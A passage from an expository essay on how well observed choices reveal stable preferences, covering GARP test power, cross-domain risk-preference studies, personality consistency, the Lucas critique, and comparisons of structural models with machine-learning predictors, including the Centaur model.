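A person can also pass the test by luck. In the bread and apples example, the two purchases violate GARP only if the first contains fewer than 3⅓ apples and the second contains fewer than 3⅓ loaves. Each condition holds for a third of the bundles that use up that occasion's budget, so someone who picked at random from those bundles both times would violate GARP only one time in nine. If the shopper had $30 on the second occasion instead of $10, the two budget lines would never cross, and no pair of purchases could violate GARP. Records of household spending often have this problem, because incomes change more than relative prices do.

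In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed measuring a test's power as the share of random choosers who would fail it. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 random choosers for several versions of their Berkeley experiment.

| Number of choices | Random choosers with no violations | Random choosers scoring above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.2% | 50.6% |
| 25 | 4.3% | 28.9% |
| 50 | 0% | 0.05% |

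Random choosers averaged only 0.60 on the index over 50 choices, so the high scores at Berkeley were not luck. The Dutch experiment had only 25 choices, and many random choosers would beat its average score of 0.881. A score at that level therefore doesn't show that a particular person chose more systematically than a random chooser.

Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, argue that researchers should take this into account whenever they report how many people pass. They use a measure of predictive success that the game theorist Reinhard Selten had proposed:

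predictive success = share of people who pass − share of possible choices that would pass

If everyone passed the two-purchase test above, predictive success would be only 1 − 8/9 = 0.11. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, 91% of the students with eight decisions passed, and 22% of random choosers would have, so predictive success was 0.69. With eleven decisions, 85% of students passed, but only 5% of random choosers would have, so predictive success rose to 0.80. The harder test gives better evidence for utility maximization even though more students failed it.

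Random choice is a weak baseline, so Andreoni and Miller also compared the real students with artificial ones, whose choice on each budget was one that some real student had made. Of these artificial students, 76% violated the axioms with eight decisions and 86% with eleven. Each real student's choices were therefore much more consistent than a mixture of different students' choices. This is good evidence that something stable about each person guided their choices, though it could have been a rule of thumb instead of an objective.

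### More options, easier tests

One might expect people to contradict themselves more often when they have more goods to choose from. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that the test becomes easier to pass instead. In their example with two budgets, 82% of possible choices satisfy GARP when there are two goods, and 95% do when there are three. If the number of purchases stays fixed and relative prices keep varying, the share that passes is at least

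1 − C e^(−cK)

where K is the number of goods, C is the number of possible cycles among the purchases, and c is a positive constant that depends on how much prices vary.

A contradiction requires a person to spend heavily on goods that were relatively cheap on another occasion. Random purchases are often that lopsided when there are only two goods. With hundreds of goods, random spending is spread thinly and comes close to an average over all prices, just as a long series of coin flips usually comes out close to half heads. Contradictions therefore become less likely, and the test loses power to detect random choice. Crawford and Tian find a large loss of power in simulations based on supermarket data. Better experimental designs can slow the loss but can't prevent it.

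Observing more choices still helps when the number of goods is moderate. Andreoni and Miller cite an earlier experiment by Aurelio Mattei with eight goods and 20 budgets, in which 99% of random choosers would have violated GARP. Between 30% and 50% of the real subjects violated it. But if an observer moves from a narrow set of options to a very wide one without seeing many more choices, full compliance with GARP becomes weaker evidence of a single objective.

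### Habits that look like objectives

Someone who always puts every token in the left-hand account gets a perfect score for consistency, because "wants as many tokens as possible on the left" is a consistent objective. That objective is strange when both accounts are equally likely to pay. If tokens on the left cost twice as much, the person could have doubled the payoff at the same odds by choosing the right. Choi and colleagues found that 29 of the 1,182 Dutch subjects almost always put everything in the same account.

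To detect such behavior, the experimenters added a mirror image of each choice, with the prices and accounts swapped, and recalculated the index. Someone who cares only about money and odds should be equally happy with either version. The average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Much of the behavior that fitted some objective therefore did not fit the one the experimenters would most naturally have attributed to their subjects.

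Other habits are harder to detect. One Berkeley subject spent almost exactly half of the budget on each account, whatever the prices. The subject may have been following a rule of thumb, or maximizing the average logarithm of the payoff, which also requires an equal split when the odds are even. If one account became twice as likely to pay as the other, a maximizer would spend two-thirds of the budget on it, while someone following the rule would still spend half. The odds stayed the same throughout each session, so the experiment could not show which explanation was right. The same ambiguity arises with the animal that presses the left lever.

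Choices can also look like a mixture of objectives. Another Berkeley subject put everything in the cheaper account when prices were far apart, as if indifferent to risk, but split the tokens almost equally when prices were close, as if determined to avoid it. Choi and colleagues attribute this to a single preference that includes a dislike of disappointment, but the formula they fitted to the subject's choices didn't explain most of the equal splits.

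### What a perfect score predicts

Even when a person does maximize a utility function, passing the test may reveal very little about their next choice. Suppose another shopper buys 4 apples and 3 loaves when apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and 3 apples and 4 loaves when the prices are reversed. Each time, the chosen bundle cost $10 and the other would have cost $11, so the shopper passes. Now suppose both goods cost $1. The table shows which new purchases would be consistent with the old ones under GARP if the shopper spends the whole budget.

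| New budget | Purchases that satisfy GARP | Share of possible purchases |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | Any | 100% |
| $7 | 3 to 4 apples, the rest in bread | 14% |
| $8 | More than 2 but fewer than 6 apples, the rest in bread | 50% |
| $10 | Anything except only apples or only bread | Almost 100% |

The prediction is precise at $7 because the shopper can just afford both of the old bundles. With $6, the shopper can afford neither, so the new choice can't conflict with a preference for them. With $10, almost any purchase contains more than the shopper could afford before, so the old choices rule out very little. A baseline such as "spends about half on each good" would at least give a definite prediction in every row.

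Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, note that the range of consistent choices narrows as an observer collects more data. Researchers who need a definite prediction sooner usually assume a formula for the utility function and estimate its parameters. The formula supplies information that the choices do not, as the assumption of simple rewards does in inverse reinforcement learning.

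Andreoni and Miller used their utility functions to predict average behavior in other people's experiments. The functions implied that between 6% and 22% of choices in a prisoner's dilemma would be cooperative, and the actual figure was 20%. They also predicted giving well in four other studies in which one person divides money with another. These predictions were accurate, but not necessarily better than a simpler method would have produced. When giving a dollar cost a dollar, Andreoni and Miller's own students gave away 23% on average, and an earlier study had found 22% and 23%. Copying the average would have worked just as well there, so the utility functions could help only where the price of giving was different.

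They left out two prominent "double-blind" studies, in which even the experimenters could not tell who had given what. People in those studies gave only 9% and 15% on average. The options and payoffs were similar, but the utility functions depended only on how much money each person received, so the functions could not predict the effect of being unobserved.

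## Do people's measured preferences predict their choices in other areas of life?

The students Andreoni and Miller studied mostly chose consistently, but all their choices were of one kind. Economists often use people's choices in one market to estimate how much they dislike risk, then use that estimate to predict their choices in another. The prediction fails if people accept different amounts of risk in different areas of life.

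Even if people's levels of risk aversion change from one area to another, their ranks may stay the same. If everyone were twice as cautious about their homes as about their cars, the most cautious driver would still be the most cautious homeowner. A forecaster could then predict who will buy the most home insurance, but not how much they will buy. Researchers usually measure the stability of ranks with a correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same rank and about 0 if a person's rank in one area doesn't help predict their rank in the other.

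### Insurance and savings

In *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011) tested whether households show the same level of risk aversion when they choose deductibles for car and home insurance. A deductible is the part of a loss that the customer has to pay. Each choice is consistent with a range of levels of risk aversion, and a single level can explain all of a household's choices only if those ranges overlap.

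Suppose a household with a 4% chance of making a home insurance claim each year pays an extra $30 a year to lower its deductible by $500. The lower deductible saves it only $20 a year on average (4% × $500), so the household must dislike risk. The same household refuses to pay $22 a year to lower its car deductible by $500, although it has a 5% chance of making a car claim and would save $25 a year on average. Anyone who disliked risk would have accepted, so no single attitude to risk fits both choices.

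Barseghyan and colleagues rejected the hypothesis of stable preferences. Many households seemed more risk-averse about their homes than about their cars, and this result held under several alternative assumptions. But their test assumes that households know their true chances of making a claim. If the household in the example believed its chances were 7% for the home and 4% for the car, it would value the two changes at $35 and $20. Both choices would then make sense for a household that is indifferent to risk.

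In *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) studied ranks instead, which require fewer assumptions about beliefs. Their data cover 12,752 employees of the aluminum company Alcoa, who made five insurance choices and decided how to invest their 401(k) retirement savings. Alcoa had just introduced new benefits in 2004, so employees were making most of the insurance choices anew. Within each area, the options differed almost only in how much financial risk the employee kept.

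Employees who took more risk than their colleagues in one area tended to do so in the others, but the correlations varied greatly. The correlation was 0.59 between short-term and long-term disability insurance, 0.40 between health and prescription drug insurance, and 0.23 between health and short-term disability insurance. It was at most 0.06 between retirement savings and any kind of insurance.

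Einav and colleagues then tested how well an employee's other choices predict each choice, using demographics as the baseline. The demographics include age, sex, race, pay and years at the company. The table shows the percentage of the variation in each choice that each set of predictors explains.

| Choice to predict | All five other choices | Other choices, without the most closely related | Demographics | Health and disability risks |
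|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance | 22.7 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| Drug insurance | 24.3 | 10.2 | 4.4 | 10.7 |
| Dental insurance | 10.2 | 7.7 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| Short-term disability insurance | 37.4 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Long-term disability insurance | 36.8 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Retirement savings | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.4 |

For every kind of insurance, people's other choices predict what they choose at least four times as well as demographics do. These other choices still predict better than demographics when the most closely related one is left out, although most of the variation then remains unexplained. For retirement savings, however, demographics predict about ten times as well as the insurance choices do.

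The insurance choices also had more in common than risk. Employees made them on the same worksheet during the same enrollment period, and in each area more than half picked the safest option. An employee who always chose the most coverage would look consistently cautious, whatever the reason. The comparison therefore shows that employees' choices in one area help predict their choices in another, but it doesn't show that a preference about risk is the reason.

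Einav and colleagues also estimated for how many employees a single level of risk aversion could describe every choice. They allowed one adjustment per area, the same for everyone, to account for things like a shared tendency to underestimate claims. Across all six choices, a single level could describe about 30% of employees with these adjustments and fewer than 10% without them. For the five insurance choices alone, the figure was 38% with adjustments, but 26% of employees had picked the safest option every time, and their choices would fit a single level almost automatically.

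A low correlation can also understate how stable preferences are. Suppose the safe option is so cheap in one area that only the least cautious employee refuses it, and so expensive in another that only the most cautious employee buys it. In a large company, the correlation between the two choices will be close to 0, even if each employee is equally cautious in both areas.

Einav and colleagues therefore used the same employees' health insurance choices a year apart as a realistic standard of comparison. Between 2003 and 2004, when Alcoa redesigned the options, the correlation was only 0.20, no higher than the correlation with a choice about a different kind of insurance. Between 2004 and 2005, when the options stayed the same, correlations were between 0.85 and 0.90, presumably because most people left their choices alone.

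The size of the stakes matters too. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) compared households' deductibles on three kinds of property insurance with the limits they chose on two kinds of liability insurance. A household's rank relative to the others was similar across choices with stakes of the same magnitude, but not across choices with very different stakes. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to explain this.

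### Questionnaires, gambles and habits

Psychologists have compared a much wider range of behavior. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin a day-long session with 39 measures of risk-taking. In 22 of these, people reported their attitudes, such as how willing they were to take risks when driving. In another eight, they reported how often they did risky things, such as smoking or gambling. The remaining nine were tasks, most with real money at stake, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that might burst.

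| Measures compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One attitude question with another | 0.20 |
| One report of risky activity with another | 0.18 |
| Attitudes with risky activities | 0.13 |
| One task with another | 0.08 |
| Attitudes with tasks | 0.06 |
| Tasks with risky activities | 0.03 |

The tasks are the closest of these measures to what economists call revealed preference, and they predicted what people did outside the laboratory least well. When Frey and colleagues ranked everyone on each task and averaged each person's ranks, the averages looked almost as they would if the ranks had been random.

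People's answers about attitudes and activities did share a general tendency to take risks. A statistical model explained only 31% of the variation in the answers. The general tendency accounted for 61% of that explained variation, or about 19% of the total. More specific tendencies, such as taking risks with health or in sport, accounted for the rest of the explained variation. When 109 people repeated the session six months later, their scores on the general tendency correlated at 0.85 with their earlier ones.

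Frey and colleagues argue that people's wish to describe themselves consistently does not fully explain why self-reports agree with each other. They cite research on impulsivity in which self-reports correlated at about 0.5 with other people's reports about them, while laboratory tasks correlated with others' reports at only about 0.1. Reeck, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues (2022) report in *Beyond money* that risk preferences measured in both economic and non-economic contexts predict financial decisions. There is less evidence about whether risk preferences predict how people's lives turn out, and Mata, Frey and colleagues describe studies of such outcomes as lacking in both psychology and economics.

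In a companion paper from 2017, Andreas Pedroni and colleagues examined six of the tasks in more detail. A person's apparent attitude to risk changed from task to task, whether the researchers measured its level, its rank or the parameters of a fitted utility model. People used different strategies in different tasks, which partly explains why the results differed. Pedroni and colleagues suggest that people may construct a preference when asked for it, rather than consult one they already have.

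The general pattern also appears in a much larger collection of data. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. They estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, at 0.61 for questions about attitudes, 0.60 for reports of risky activities and 0.25 for tasks. It was 0.91 for reports of smoking, which is a habit as much as a preference. Different measures agreed poorly with each other.

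In a 2019 study by Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez, laboratory games about generosity and trust also did a poor job of explaining both the help people gave outside the games and the past behavior they reported. The same people played several of these games and then faced requests that seemed unrelated to the experiment, such as being asked to donate or to help carry boxes.

### The effect of averaging

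Psychologists had argued about similar findings for decades. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed studies that compared people's behavior in different situations, and found that the correlations rarely exceeded 0.3. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie or steal. The average correlation between one test of honesty and another was only about 0.2, so whether a child cheated on a test did little to predict whether the same child would steal.

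Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that a single act is a poor measure of a person, just as a single question is a poor test of intelligence. He had people record their feelings and behavior every day for several weeks. One day's record was usually a poor predictor of another's, but averages over many days often correlated with each other at 0.8 or more.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose each act reflects a person's general tendency plus influences that are different every time, and the tendency accounts for 20% of the variation between people. Two single acts then correlate at 0.20. Averaging ten acts leaves the tendency's contribution at 0.20 but cuts that of the other influences from 0.80 to 0.08. The correlation between two such averages is 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.08) = 0.71. In general, if single acts correlate at r, averages of k acts correlate at

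kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Averaging helps much less if the forecaster wants to predict one new act, because the new act is as noisy as ever.

| Acts averaged | Correlation with another average of as many acts | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.45 |

Mischel and Epstein could therefore both be right. Past behavior can predict how honest a child will be over a year while barely predicting whether the child will cheat tomorrow. The last column also shows that even a perfect measure of generosity would only imperfectly predict how someone responds to a single request for help. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's result is thus weak evidence against a general tendency to be generous, and better evidence that people's choices in a game don't predict whether they will help on a particular occasion.

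In 1982, Mischel and Philip Peake objected that Epstein had mostly averaged over time, not across situations. They observed many forms of conscientiousness in college students, such as punctuality and neat notes. Averaging repeated observations made each form look much more stable over time, but the average correlation between different forms rose only to about 0.13.

Suppose a general tendency accounts for 10% of the variation in how people act, a stable reaction to the particular situation for 30%, and chance for 60%. Averaging 20 acts in one situation reduces the contribution of chance from 0.60 to 0.03. That average would correlate at 0.40 ÷ 0.43 = 0.93 with the average of another 20 acts in the same situation, but at only 0.10 ÷ 0.43 = 0.23 with the average of 20 acts in a different situation. An average of one act from each of 20 situations would correlate at 0.69 with a similar average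 from 20 other situations. A forecaster who wants to know how someone will behave in general should therefore observe a few acts in many situations, much as inverse reinforcement learning needs varied environments more than extra demonstrations.

### Stable reactions to situations

Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued in 1995 that reactions to particular situations are a stable part of personality and shouldn't be averaged away. Much of their evidence came from many hours of observing children at a summer camp. Two children might be equally aggressive overall, but one might become aggressive when adults gave warnings and the other when peers approached. These if-then patterns were fairly stable for each child over the summer.

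An if-then pattern is a policy in the sense used for the animal at the levers. An observer who has learned the pattern can predict the child's behavior in familiar situations better than someone who knows only how the child behaves on average. To predict how the child will react to a new coach, the observer also needs to know whether the child will see the coach as an adult giving warnings or as more like a friend. An inferred goal, such as avoiding adult control, might help, but the same pattern could come from another goal or from habit.

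*Change is Hard* (Chen, Bisberg and colleagues, 2026) followed 4,830 people who had each played at least 50 competitive games of both League of Legends and Teamfight Tactics. In League of Legends, players choose a character before the match and tend to win more if they specialize in a few. In Teamfight Tactics, the available pieces are partly random, and players who can switch between strategies tend to do better. Players were nevertheless consistent across the two games in how widely they varied their play.

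A forecaster who assumed that these players only wanted to win, and knew how to, would have predicted that specialists in the first game would become flexible in the second. Predicting that players would keep their style would have been more accurate. The style could be a habit or a preference, since a player may enjoy variety enough to accept some losses for it. All the players had chosen to play both games often, so the sample may exclude people who disliked the incentives of either game.

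In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) estimate that less carries over. For each of 1,667 Reddit users, they took three posts from different forums and had a language model fill in personality, values and risk questionnaires as if it had written each post. Differences between people accounted for only 26% to 28% of the variation in the answers, and the researchers attribute the rest to context.

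However, the remainder also includes measurement error, which may be large. Harry and colleagues extracted information from the posts with two methods, whose scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average. They argue that noise does not explain the remainder, because the between-person share was nearly the same for all 26 traits and for both methods. But the scoring procedure could equally have produced such uniform results across traits as different as extraversion and attitudes to gambling.

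### Why preferences seem to change

The correlations are low partly because the measurements are noisy. A standard correction for noise divides the correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. In Frey and colleagues' data, reliability, measured as the correlation between test and retest, averaged 0.46 for tasks and 0.65 for reports of risky activities. Applying the correction to the averages raises the correlation between tasks from 0.08 to about 0.17, and the correlation between tasks and risky activities from 0.03 to about 0.05. When Frey and colleagues corrected each pair separately, the gap between the tasks and the other measures remained. Random noise also can't easily explain why so many households were more cautious about their homes than about their cars.

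Households could seem more cautious about their homes than their cars because they overestimate the risk to their homes or underestimate the risk to their cars. Beliefs could also explain some changes in rank, since one employee may worry more about illness and another about the stock market. Controlling for employees' actual health and disability risks barely changed Einav and colleagues' correlations, but employees may misjudge those risks. Beliefs are a weaker explanation for disagreements between laboratory lotteries, because the experimenters state the odds.

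Framing, the way a choice is presented, explains those disagreements more easily. People tend to calculate when choosing from a list of lotteries and to go by feel when faced with a balloon that might burst, and Pedroni and colleagues did find that people changed strategies. Framing might also explain part of the gap between insurance and retirement savings, because employees chose their savings in a different format and could change them at any time. It is a weaker explanation for Frey and colleagues' finding that specific tendencies, such as taking risks with health, showed up across questionnaires with different wording and formats.

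That finding fits better with preferences that differ by area. Someone can enjoy skiing off-piste and dislike gambling without being mistaken about either. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people give different answers when they repeat many of the tasks. The correlation between insurance and savings choices was higher, though still below 0.1, among employees who were better paid or actively managed their investments. Einav and colleagues suggest that these employees may make fewer mistakes in turning their preferences into choices, which would mean that the low correlation among the others partly reflects error.

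A researcher could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time: repeating a choice to measure noise, stating the odds to remove differences in belief, and rewording the options to test for framing. Only disagreement that remains after these changes would be good evidence of different preferences. Even then, a model with a separate preference for every area would fit any behavior and predict nothing about an unobserved area. As a compromise, Einav and colleagues recommend that economists who have to borrow estimates of risk aversion take them from contexts similar to the one they want to predict.

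## When the setting changes, do goal-based models beat pattern-fitting models?

Preferences measured in one area of life often fail to predict people's choices in another, but other methods may fail there too. Economists have compared goal-based models with pattern-fitting models by fitting both in one setting and testing them in another. Pattern-fitting models learn from past cases what usually happens in given circumstances, without attributing goals to anyone.

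### The Lucas critique

The main reason to expect goal-based models to predict better when the setting changes is the Lucas critique, which Robert Lucas illustrated with inflation and unemployment. In the data available in the 1960s, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. Lucas argued that the pattern existed only because people had not expected the inflation. If a government made high inflation its policy, workers and firms would come to expect it and adjust their wages and prices, and unemployment would rise again. In the 1970s, many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together.

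A "structural" model separates people's preferences from the rules they face, so an economist can change the rules in the model and predict what people would do. This assumes that preferences stay the same when the rules change, which is doubtful when someone's attitude to risk varies from one area of life to another. It also assumes that the economist inferred the right preferences.

### Valuing lotteries in 44 groups

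Andrews and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on choices about risk. Their data came from 14 published papers and covered 44 groups of people, with 72 to 8,906 answers per group. Each answer is the guaranteed amount of money that a person considered exactly as good as a lottery with two possible prizes.

Their simplest economic model, expected utility, assumes that people assign a utility to each prize and average those utilities, weighted by probability. The researchers fitted one number, which sets how quickly extra money loses its value. Their other economic model, cumulative prospect theory, has four numbers. It allows for people treating losses differently from gains and misjudging probabilities, so it describes both a goal and the errors people make in pursuing it.

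One pattern-fitting method was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree uses yes-or-no questions, such as whether the larger prize is above $20, to sort lotteries into bins, then predicts the average answer in the bin. The other method was kernel regression, which gives the most weight to the answers to similar lotteries.

When the researchers fitted and tested the models within a single group, both pattern-fitting methods beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, though by small margins. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times.

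They then fitted each model to one group and tested it on each of the other 43, which gives 44 × 43 = 1,892 transfer errors per model. Their forecast interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of these errors. If a new group comes from the same population of groups as the 44, the chance that its error falls inside the interval is at least

2τ(n − r)/(n + 1) − 1

where τ is the upper percentile (0.95), n is the number of groups (44) and r is the number used for fitting (1). This comes to 81%. It is below 90% because the new group may be unlike any that the researchers have seen.

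| Model | Transfer error, in dollars | Transfer error ÷ lowest achievable error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.56 to 16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 |
| Prospect theory | 2.46 to 15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 |
| Random forest | 2.71 to 31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | 2.75 to 33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 |

The intervals start in almost the same place, but those of the pattern-fitting methods extend about twice as far in dollars. The random forest still beat prospect theory in about 35% of the pairs of groups, though rarely by much. In the worst pair, its error was more than 32 times as large as prospect theory's. All the models could do badly in a new group, so goal-based predictions did become less accurate. But the economic models, which did slightly worse than the pattern-fitting methods within a group, did much better in the hardest transfers.

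### New people and new lotteries

The groups differed in who took part and in which lotteries they valued. To separate these two differences, Andrews and colleagues repeated the test on 30 groups from a single study of 30 countries, which used almost the same lotteries everywhere. The economic models' advantage disappeared, and the intervals for transfer error were nearly identical for all the methods. If Peruvians and Poles value the same lottery differently, a utility function fitted to Polish data will mispredict Peruvian valuations, just as a random forest fitted to that data will.

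The advantage appeared when the lotteries changed. In the researchers' example, the only training data are about a lottery with an equal chance of $10 or nothing, which people value at $3. The models then have to predict the value of a lottery with a 10% chance of $20 and a 90% chance of $10, and the true answer is $11. A decision tree predicts $3 because that is the only answer in its training data. Expected utility can explain the $3 by a dislike of risk, which implies a value of just under $11 for the new lottery.

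The researchers also tried to predict the ratio of the random forest's error to prospect theory's from the lotteries alone, without data on how people had valued them. Their predictions had 70% less squared error than always guessing the average ratio. In three of the groups, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. When the models were fitted to one of these groups, the random forest's error was on average about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times when they were fitted to any other group. The gap narrowed when the models were fitted to three groups at once. Pattern-fitting methods therefore did worst when their training data covered little of what they later had to predict.

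It is less clear how much of the advantage comes from attributing a goal. One version of prospect theory assumes that people value every dollar equally and only misjudge probabilities. Its interval for transfer error, $2.48 to $17.19, is close to those of the versions that also fit people's attitudes to money. The useful assumption may just be that people want more money and give likelier prizes more weight. A formula that attributes no goal, such as "people name four-fifths of the average payoff", would also have given a sensible prediction for the new lottery. Andrews and colleagues did not compare their models with such a formula, and a random forest is easy to beat here because it cannot predict values outside the range it was trained on.

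### Forecasting a new railway and a new subsidy

The economist Daniel McFadden made the best-known forecast of this kind in the early 1970s, before the BART rail system opened in the San Francisco Bay Area. Records of past journeys contained no BART trips, so nobody could fit a pattern of BART use to them. McFadden's team surveyed commuters about how they already traveled and estimated how much they disliked each extra minute and dollar. The team then described BART by its times and fares, added it to the commuters' existing options, and applied the softmax rule to predict that 6.3% of commuters would use it. The official forecast was 15%, and the actual figure was 6.2%.

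A match that close must be partly luck. The method also assumes that commuters judge a train by the features the survey measured. If they had liked or hated trains for some other reason, their earlier journeys would not have shown it. Still, this was a real forecast of how people would respond to a new option.

A subsidy changes the consequences of existing options. In 1997 the Mexican government began an experiment called Progresa in 506 rural villages. In 320 of them, chosen at random, poor families received money for each child who attended school regularly. The payments came to about two-thirds of what a child could earn by working. In *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, Wolpin and Todd (2006) used only data from before the program began to fit a model of parents' decisions about schooling and having children. They then compared its predictions with what the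 subsidized families did.

A later, simpler model by the same economists shows how data without a subsidy can predict the effect of one. *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference* (Gechter, Samii and colleagues, 2018) sets out the argument. Suppose a family earns 10,000 pesos without the child's help, the child could earn 3,000, and a grant pays 2,000 if the child goes to school. The family can spend 12,000 if the child studies and 13,000 if the child works. An unsubsidized family that earns 12,000 without the child's help, and whose child could earn 1,000, faces the same choice. In general, the matching unsubsidized family has other income that is higher by the amount of the grant and a child's wage that is lower by the same amount. If families care only about how much they can spend and whether the child is in school, matched families should act alike,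 so economists can predict how a family would respond to the grant from what its unsubsidized match already does.

This works only if the data include families like that and they don't differ from the other families in some other way. If child wages are low mainly in villages where parents care more about education, the forecast will exaggerate the effect of the grant.

The table compares the 2006 model's predictions with actual school attendance in 1998. The figures come from Chen (2018), *Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods*.

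| Children | Attendance without subsidy | Attendance with subsidy | Predicted with subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls, 12 to 15 | 66.5% | 74.4% | 74.9% |
| Boys, 12 to 15 | 72.5% | 76.3% | 77.1% |
| Girls, 12 to 15, behind in school | 58.7% | 71.4% | 72.3% |
| Boys, 12 to 15, behind in school | 67.4% | 71.6% | 72.9% |
| Girls, 13 to 15, behind, finished primary school | 44.4% | 51.5% | 58.7% |
| Boys, 13 to 15, behind, finished primary school | 57.1% | 58.3% | 66.7% |

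The model's average error was 2.8 percentage points, counting two groups of younger children, nearly all of whom attended anyway. A baseline that assumed the subsidy would change nothing, and so predicted the same attendance as for unsubsidized children that year, would have had an average error of 5.1 points. Attributing a goal to parents therefore removed almost half of the baseline's error. The model did not do better for children who had finished primary school. For boys in that group, its error was 8.4 points, while the baseline's was only 1.2.

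### Pattern-fitting models on the same subsidy

Chen trained five machine learning models on the unsubsidized families and predicted attendance among the subsidized ones. The models' average errors ranged from 2.15 to 2.54 points, all smaller than the structural model's. Chen concludes that the problem Lucas described is "very mild" for this policy.

The margin is small, and Chen's sample included some children whom Wolpin and Todd had left out. A more serious problem is that two of the five models, Chen reports, failed to capture the subsidy's effect. One of them, a single decision tree called CART, did not use household income at all. It predicted that 80% of girls aged 12 to 15 would attend, although only 67% to 71% of the unsubsidized girls in Chen's data had done so. CART sorts children into groups and predicts the most common outcome in each group for every child in it, which exaggerates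 attendance wherever most children attend. That error probably offset the missing subsidy effect.

These results show that a model can predict the level of attendance under a new policy without predicting anyone's response to it. A government deciding whether to pay for the policy needs to know that response. A better test of the Lucas critique would be to run each model with and without the subsidy and compare the difference in predicted attendance with the experiment's result.

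In a longer simulation, the structural model did better. Chen started from the year each couple married and simulated their income, pregnancies and children's schooling up to 1997 or 1998. The structural model's attendance rates stayed within 10 percentage points of the real ones for every group, while some machine learning models were off by as much as 30. Chen attributes these larger errors to poor predictions of income and pregnancy, which the models had to make from the few facts known about a couple at marriage. The test covered families from the training data, so it is stronger evidence about long chains of prediction than about new settings.

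### From Mexico to Morocco

Gechter and colleagues asked which methods could have been used to guide a similar subsidy in Morocco before the country ran its own experiment. They used each method to choose which children to subsidize, then scored the choices by the enrollment gained in the Moroccan experiment, minus the cost of the payments.

| Method | Main source of the prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
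| Average effects by age and sex | Mexican experiment | Among the best |
| Random forest | Mexican experiment | Significantly worse than averages by age and sex |
| Flexible structural model | Unsubsidized Moroccan families | Only slightly better than subsidizing everyone |
| Structural model with a fixed formula | Unsubsidized Moroccan families | Among the best |

Liang's 2025 review cites this work as showing that structural models give better recommendations in new settings than black-box methods. The results in the table are more mixed. One structural model did well, but so did a simple average that attributes no goal to anyone. The average recommended paying for 13% of children, and that structural model for almost none. The difference in their scores was not statistically significant.

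Gechter and colleagues think that the random forest learned quirks of the Mexican program, which they call "contextual overfitting". The flexible structural model, which used the argument above about incomes and child wages, seems to have failed because it fit the noise in its Moroccan data too closely. The other structural model avoided this by using a fixed formula, and the simplest method avoided it by averaging over everyone of the same age and sex. The structural models also learned from Moroccan families, while the other methods learned mainly from Mexican ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of assuming a goal from the effect of using local data. The researchers call the results preliminary because they have covered only one of the pairs of countries they plan to study.

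### Centaur: predicting choices without a utility function

The strongest evidence for pattern-fitting comes from Centaur, a model trained on far more data, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues introduced in *Nature* in 2025. They started with a general language model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contained more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Centaur has no explicit utility function. It uses the instructions and the choices so far to assign a probability to each possible next choice.

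In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the behavior of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did. Binz and colleagues then tested it on a familiar task with a new cover story (magic carpets instead of spaceships), a learning task with three options when no training experiment had exactly three, and logical reasoning questions, a kind of task missing from the training data. Centaur beat the language model it was built from on all three. It also beat the established cognitive models, which assume that people are trying to earn rewards, on the magic carpet and three-option tasks.

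The magic carpet task has two steps. A player's first choice usually, but not always, leads to a particular place, where a second choice may earn a reward. Players who plan ahead consider where each first choice usually leads, while others repeat whatever came before a reward. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Centaur's average score for predicting people's choices in the two-step task was 0.51. This is −0.51 on the scale used for the mouse and the cheese, on which a coin flip scores −0.69. Centaur therefore typically gave about 60% probability to the choice a person made. When it played by itself, it also reproduced the human mixture of planners, non-planners and people in between.

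*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* objects that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning the opening move, so its resemblance to human players doesn't show that it works as they do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more broadly that Centaur is a model of behavior without cognition. It could probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, including data that didn't come from humans. Neither paper disputes Centaur's accuracy. A forecaster may not care how a model works as long as its predictions are right, but the mechanism matters when the rules change, as with the two tic-tac-toe programs.

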